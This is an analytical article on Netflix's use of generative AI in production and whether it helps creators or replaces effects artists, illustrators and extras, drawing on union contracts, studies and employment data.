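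Sarandos said in October 2025 that AI "doesn't automatically make you a great storyteller if you're not", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Netflix goes ‘all in’ on generative AI as entertainment industry remains divided*. An experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024 partly supports him. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but the most creative writers gained little and the weaker ones gained most. The tool narrowed the gap between them without replacing the talent of the best writers. However, an eight-sentence story is very different from a television series, and the models have improved a lot since the experiment.

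Whether AI is a better tool depends on the job. An artist can generate a crowd sooner with AI but can't easily go back and change how one man waves. Netflix's July disclosure gave no measure of quality for the 300 titles, so it doesn't show whether AI made the programmes better. The fifth step depends on the fourth and on how Netflix uses any savings, which Sarandos expected to go into more programmes.

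Even if all five steps are true, they don't show that artists will keep their jobs. A camera that lets a great photographer work without an assistant is a better tool for the photographer, but the assistant loses work. Sarandos didn't claim in July that nobody would lose work, but listeners could easily have taken "AI helps creators" to mean that.

### Who counts as a creator

Film budgets separate "above-the-line" people, such as writers, directors, producers and leading actors, from the "below-the-line" crew. The critic in POV Magazine argues that Netflix's approach protects directors and producers, at least for now, but not visual researchers or compositors. The critic reasons that the footage was cheaper because Netflix didn't have to pay people to stage scenes or search archives.

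This is a fair inference about some of the saving, though nobody outside the production knows whose hours fell. Compositors may be a poor example, because they still have to fit a generated crowd around the filmed actors. The artists who build and animate digital people seem more at risk. The Desk (2025) wrote that conventional effects need "legions of artists", and a video model can skip much of their work.

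Planning artists are in a similar position. Set references were the first use Sarandos listed in July. Armstrong reported that after the *El Eternauta* announcement, Simone Ferriani, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, asked whether the technology was there to empower people or replace them. Suppose a production designer used to hire an illustrator for three weeks to draw a railway station from several angles. If she now generates 40 stations herself and hires the illustrator for four days to fix the best one, AI has helped the designer and replaced most of the illustrator's work.

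If a director films 30 extras instead of 60 and generates the rest with AI, the other 30 lose a day's work and pay. They never find out, because nobody tells them they would have been in the scene.

### Directors who refuse and directors who don't

The director Guillermo del Toro said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. Gerut noted that he was promoting *Frankenstein* at the time, which he had made for Netflix. Sarandos's best reply is that nobody forced del Toro to use it. Netflix paid for and released the film, and del Toro had a full-size ship built for it. A director with his reputation can refuse a tool and keep his job, but a junior effects artist who refuses may not get the next contract.

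Other directors have welcomed the technology. Ava DuVernay defended using it to animate archive photographs in *14th*. According to POV Magazine, the Indian director Rajkumar Hirani made an AI-generated short documentary in which Gandhi marvels at modern India, and plans to use the tools in future films. Ars Technica reported that when Darren Aronofsky's studio released its AI series about 1776, Ben Bitonti, his partner at Time Studios, described the work as "not replacing craft but expanding what's possible".

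Several of the best-known supporters have a business interest in AI. Ben Affleck sold InterPositive to Netflix, Aronofsky runs an AI studio, James Cameron is on the board of Stability AI, and POV Magazine describes Martin Scorsese as a partner of the AI company Black Forest Labs. They may still be right, and some probably took these roles because they already liked the tools. But their experience mainly shows that AI can be good for a director. Del Toro's refusal doesn't contradict that, and most effects artists would accept it.

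### What artists and writers object to

Effects workers' main objection is that studios will use AI to avoid paying them. PC Gamer's *We remain convinced that AI represents an incredible opportunity* made this complaint about *El Eternauta*. It also reported that more effects artists were negotiating protections through IATSE, the union for behind-the-scenes workers in American film and television. Netflix answered that *El Eternauta* couldn't have afforded to make the shot with conventional effects, so no artist lost work on it.

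When Cameron called in 2025 for effects to cost half as much, he said he didn't mean laying off half the staff, because artists who finished a shot sooner could move on to another. But if artists work twice as fast, studios have to order twice as many shots to keep the same number of artists employed, and he didn't explain who would pay for the extra shots.

Animators and Netflix disagreed about whether AI helps or replaces creators well before the July 2026 disclosure. In early 2023, Netflix Japan released *The Dog & The Boy*, a three-minute animated short from WIT Studio with AI-generated backgrounds. Fortune (2023) reported that Netflix called it an experiment to help an industry with a labour shortage, and that artists accused the company of trying not to pay them. The credits added to the criticism by listing the background designer as "AI (+Human)". Japanese animation was short of staff,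 but low pay was one well-known reason, so higher wages would also have been a remedy.

Writers object to how developers trained the models as well as to how studios use them. Written By, the magazine of the Writers Guild of America West, describes generative AI models as built on "mass theft" of writers' work. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of Netflix and six other companies, asking them to act against the alleged theft. InterPositive filmed its own training material, which answers the objection only for that material. The 300 titles presumably involved many tools from other companies, and Netflix hasn't identified those tools.

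Some critics also fear that programmes will start to look alike. POV Magazine's critic complains that AI images copy the style of other people's creations, and a model trained on existing films will tend towards what is common in them. Doshi and Hauser found in an experiment that stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without, even though readers liked them better individually. A director might be right that AI improved her series, even if viewers get a duller catalogue overall.

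InterPositive's method could reduce this problem because it builds a model from each production's own footage, which should bring the images closer to that production's look. A careful director can also reject anything generic. The risk seems greater with establishing shots and background crowds, which viewers rarely watch closely and a busy production team may accept as soon as they look plausible.

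### Writers' and directors' contracts

The American writers', actors' and directors' unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents Netflix and the other big studios. AI was a major issue in the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023. All three unions agreed on new contracts in 2026.

The 2023 writers' contract established that AI is not a writer. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America, explains that a studio therefore can't give a writer a chatbot's screenplay and pay her only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats her as the screenplay's first writer. The studio must also tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. She may use AI herself if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to.

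The 2026 contract keeps these terms and also requires studios to notify the guild when they license scripts, or programmes based on them, for training a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, according to WGA, but it cannot veto the licence. Members approved the contract with more than 90% of the vote, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*.

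This has little bearing on the July disclosure, because Netflix listed crowds, battles, establishing shots and planning images, and gave no example of AI writing a script.

The directors' contract is more relevant. The Directors Guild of America's announcement (DGA, 2026) lists "Director's control over AI-generated footage" among the gains, along with an employer-funded training programme in new skills. The Miami Herald used a weaker word, reporting that directors must "oversee" such footage. Under either wording, a producer shouldn't be able to add a generated battle without the director's knowledge. *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (Nolan and Hollander, 2026) announced the result of the members' vote on 26 June.

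These terms fit Sarandos's argument well. A director who controls the generated footage, and whose employer pays for her to learn the software, is a creator with a new tool, but the effects artist who makes the shot doesn't have that control.

### What actors and extras won

In 2023 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, accused the studios of wanting to scan extras, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose (Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*). The studios called a similar accusation false. They said their proposal allowed studios to use a scan only in the film the extra was hired for, and required consent and payment for any other use (AMPTP's *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers*).

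The final contract was fairly close to what the studios said they had offered, but with more protection. It covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* sets out the main terms:

- A producer needs the performer's consent to use a replica in material she didn't perform, and has to describe the use reasonably specifically.
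- A principal actor generally gets paid for the days she would have worked in person.
- An extra's pay for making the replica also covers its use in the same film, but the producer can't use it to avoid hiring her.
- The producer doesn't need new consent for many routine changes in post-production, such as adjusting make-up, clothing or timing, or adding visual effects.

Union terms cover only a certain number of extras on a production, and producers can't use replicas to fill those places. The number is 85 for large cinema films, and the 2026 contract clarifies that it also applies to streaming films that cost at least $30 million and run at least 85 minutes, according to Everyset, a production software company. A director who wants 60 extras on such a film has to hire 60 people, but if she wants 300, the rule protects only the first 85.

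The 2026 contract took effect on 1 July, after a vote that Screen Daily reported as 91.4% in favour. It closes a gap created by software that can copy an actor from ordinary footage without a scan. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that such copies now clearly have the same protection as scanned ones. This could matter for InterPositive, which trains on a production's daily footage. Correcting the light on an actor's face probably counts as a routine change, but generating a line she never spoke would need her consent. Studios also can't use a replica to replace an actor during a strike, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios* reported.

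The actors' union, like the writers', will get notice when a studio sells access to its work for AI training. But the actors' clause applies only to licences for unaffiliated companies whose AI systems are commercially available to the public. Netflix owns InterPositive and doesn't plan to sell the company's tools, so training them on Netflix programmes appears to fall outside the clause.

### Invented performers

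SAG-AFTRA had hoped to make producers pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated one that doesn't copy anyone recognisable. The studios refused this "Tilly Tax", nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes the compromise, in which producers state that they won't give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it adds "significant additional value". They have to notify the union and bargain first, and show that a replica of a real actor wouldn't do as well. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, and the damages can exceed what an actor would have earned.

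The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this will put studios off because they can't predict what an arbitrator will decide. He expects the process to take about a month, which is a long wait for a production with a shooting schedule. He may be right for now, but the first few decisions will reduce the uncertainty, and if they favour the studios, they will remove most of the deterrent.

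The rule probably does not cover a generated crowd. The definition requires a "role" for which the producer has hired no human and a figure that gives the clear impression of being a real performer. A smeared face in the back row of a street scene does not seem to be a role, and in most cases a human would not otherwise have played it. The minimum daily rate for an extra is now $231, according to SAGindie, so hiring 2,940 people to fill the street below Washington's balcony would cost about $680,000 a day before costumes. Without AI, the production would have used conventional digital figures or a smaller crowd.

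### What the contracts leave free

The table compares uses of generative AI that Netflix has named since October 2025 with the American terms. The entries are interpretations of the published summaries, and an arbitrator could disagree with some of them.

| Use | What the terms require | Work they leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Set and costume images | Nothing in the three contracts | Illustrators and other planning artists |
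| Enhanced crowds | Consent for copies of real extras; people first, up to the covered number | Extras above that number; artists who build digital crowds |
| Historical battles | As for crowds; bargaining over a synthetic performer in a human role | Effects artists |
| Establishing shots | The director's control over generated footage | Matte painters and modellers |
| Younger faces | Consent, unless the change counts as routine | Make-up and effects artists |

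Illustrators and set designers often have some protection through IATSE. Under its 2024 contract with the studios, employers can't require workers to write AI prompts in a way that displaces other covered workers. The Animation Guild, part of IATSE, won notice and consultation over generative AI the same year, but no right to refuse it. Effects staff at Marvel and Disney voted to join IATSE in 2023, but most effects artists work for outside companies without a union contract. As quoted by Willison, Netflix's rules for production partners require consent before AI replaces union-covered work, so the rules offer these artists little protection.

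The American agreements also mostly don't apply in India and Brazil, where *Glory* and *Brasil 70* were made. The new actors' terms had been in force for only 15 days when Netflix published its count, so American productions must have done nearly all of their work on the 300 titles under the 2023 terms. Until now, studios have been able to dub an actor into another language with a replica of her voice without asking her. They will need her consent only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027.

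### Jobs in effects, animation and post-production

Reliable employment figures are scarce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts special effects artists and animators as an occupation, but its main survey goes only to employers, so it leaves out the self-employed, who are common in this business. The survey also includes people who work on games and advertising, and it combines three years of responses, so a sudden drop in television effects work could take years to show up.

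The best-known figures on AI come from a late-2023 survey of 300 entertainment executives by the consultancy CVL Economics. Three-quarters said AI had contributed to cutting, reducing or merging jobs in their division. The consultancy estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. The Animation Guild helped pay for the study. More importantly, the estimate relies on executives' predictions of what they would do, and it counts jobs that would change as well as jobs that would be lost. It can't show how many people lost work, even now that the three years are almost over.

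The evidence that the industry shrank for other reasons is much stronger. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, counted about 19,700 days of location shooting in 2025, 16% fewer than the year before. When the effects group Technicolor collapsed in February 2025, putting thousands of people out of work, its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, the 2023 writers' strike and the cost of an earlier corporate split. The Writers Guild's summary of its 2026 contract also refers to an "industry contraction" that had reduced the number of jobs, without attributing it to AI.

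Work has also moved abroad. Canada, Britain and Australia offer subsidies for effects work, and large effects companies have many of their artists in India, where wages are lower. In response, the Directors Guild got studio heads to promise in 2026 that they would lobby for a federal tax incentive for American production.

Suppose a country has 10,000 effects artists. Studios order 20% less work, which leaves jobs for 8,000. They move a tenth of the remaining work abroad, which leaves 7,200. AI then saves 5% of the hours on the rest, which leaves 6,840. The country has lost 3,160 jobs, 360 of them to AI. An artist who lost her job that year probably didn't lose it to AI, though she would have good reason to worry about it. If AI saved half the hours instead of 5%, it would account for 3,600 of 6,400 lost jobs.

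Netflix changed content chiefs when it cut jobs in October, and Stout reported that executives linked that change to slow viewing in the United States. No source shows that AI caused the layoffs, so they aren't evidence of whether the tools help creators or replace them.

Counting the effects artists credited in successive seasons of the same series would be a simple way to get better evidence. The totals would be too low, because effects companies often leave people out of the credits, but a steep fall across many series with similar effects would still be strong evidence that the tools are replacing artists. Netflix could measure the change more accurately using the hours on its suppliers' bills.

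### The rescued shots

The strongest evidence for Sarandos's side is his claim that AI saved shots that productions would otherwise have dropped. If the makers of *El Eternauta* would have cut the collapsing building without AI, then using it gave artists work that wouldn't have existed, took no one's job, and let the director keep the shot.

That doesn't necessarily mean more work overall, because the money may have come from elsewhere in the budget. A producer might pay for a newly affordable $200,000 battle scene by cutting two days of filming, which would shift work from the crew to effects artists. Still, a tool that makes something possible for the first time probably adds work.

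Netflix said that in "some cases" the tools made possible shots that productions would otherwise have gone without, while it claimed lower costs for the tools in general. Those extra shots add hours for workers, but using the tools to lower the cost of a shot that would have been made anyway usually removes hours. Netflix didn't say how many titles contained such extra shots. It could be ten or 200, and the rest may include routine clean-up, planning pictures and background replacements that someone would otherwise have done by hand.
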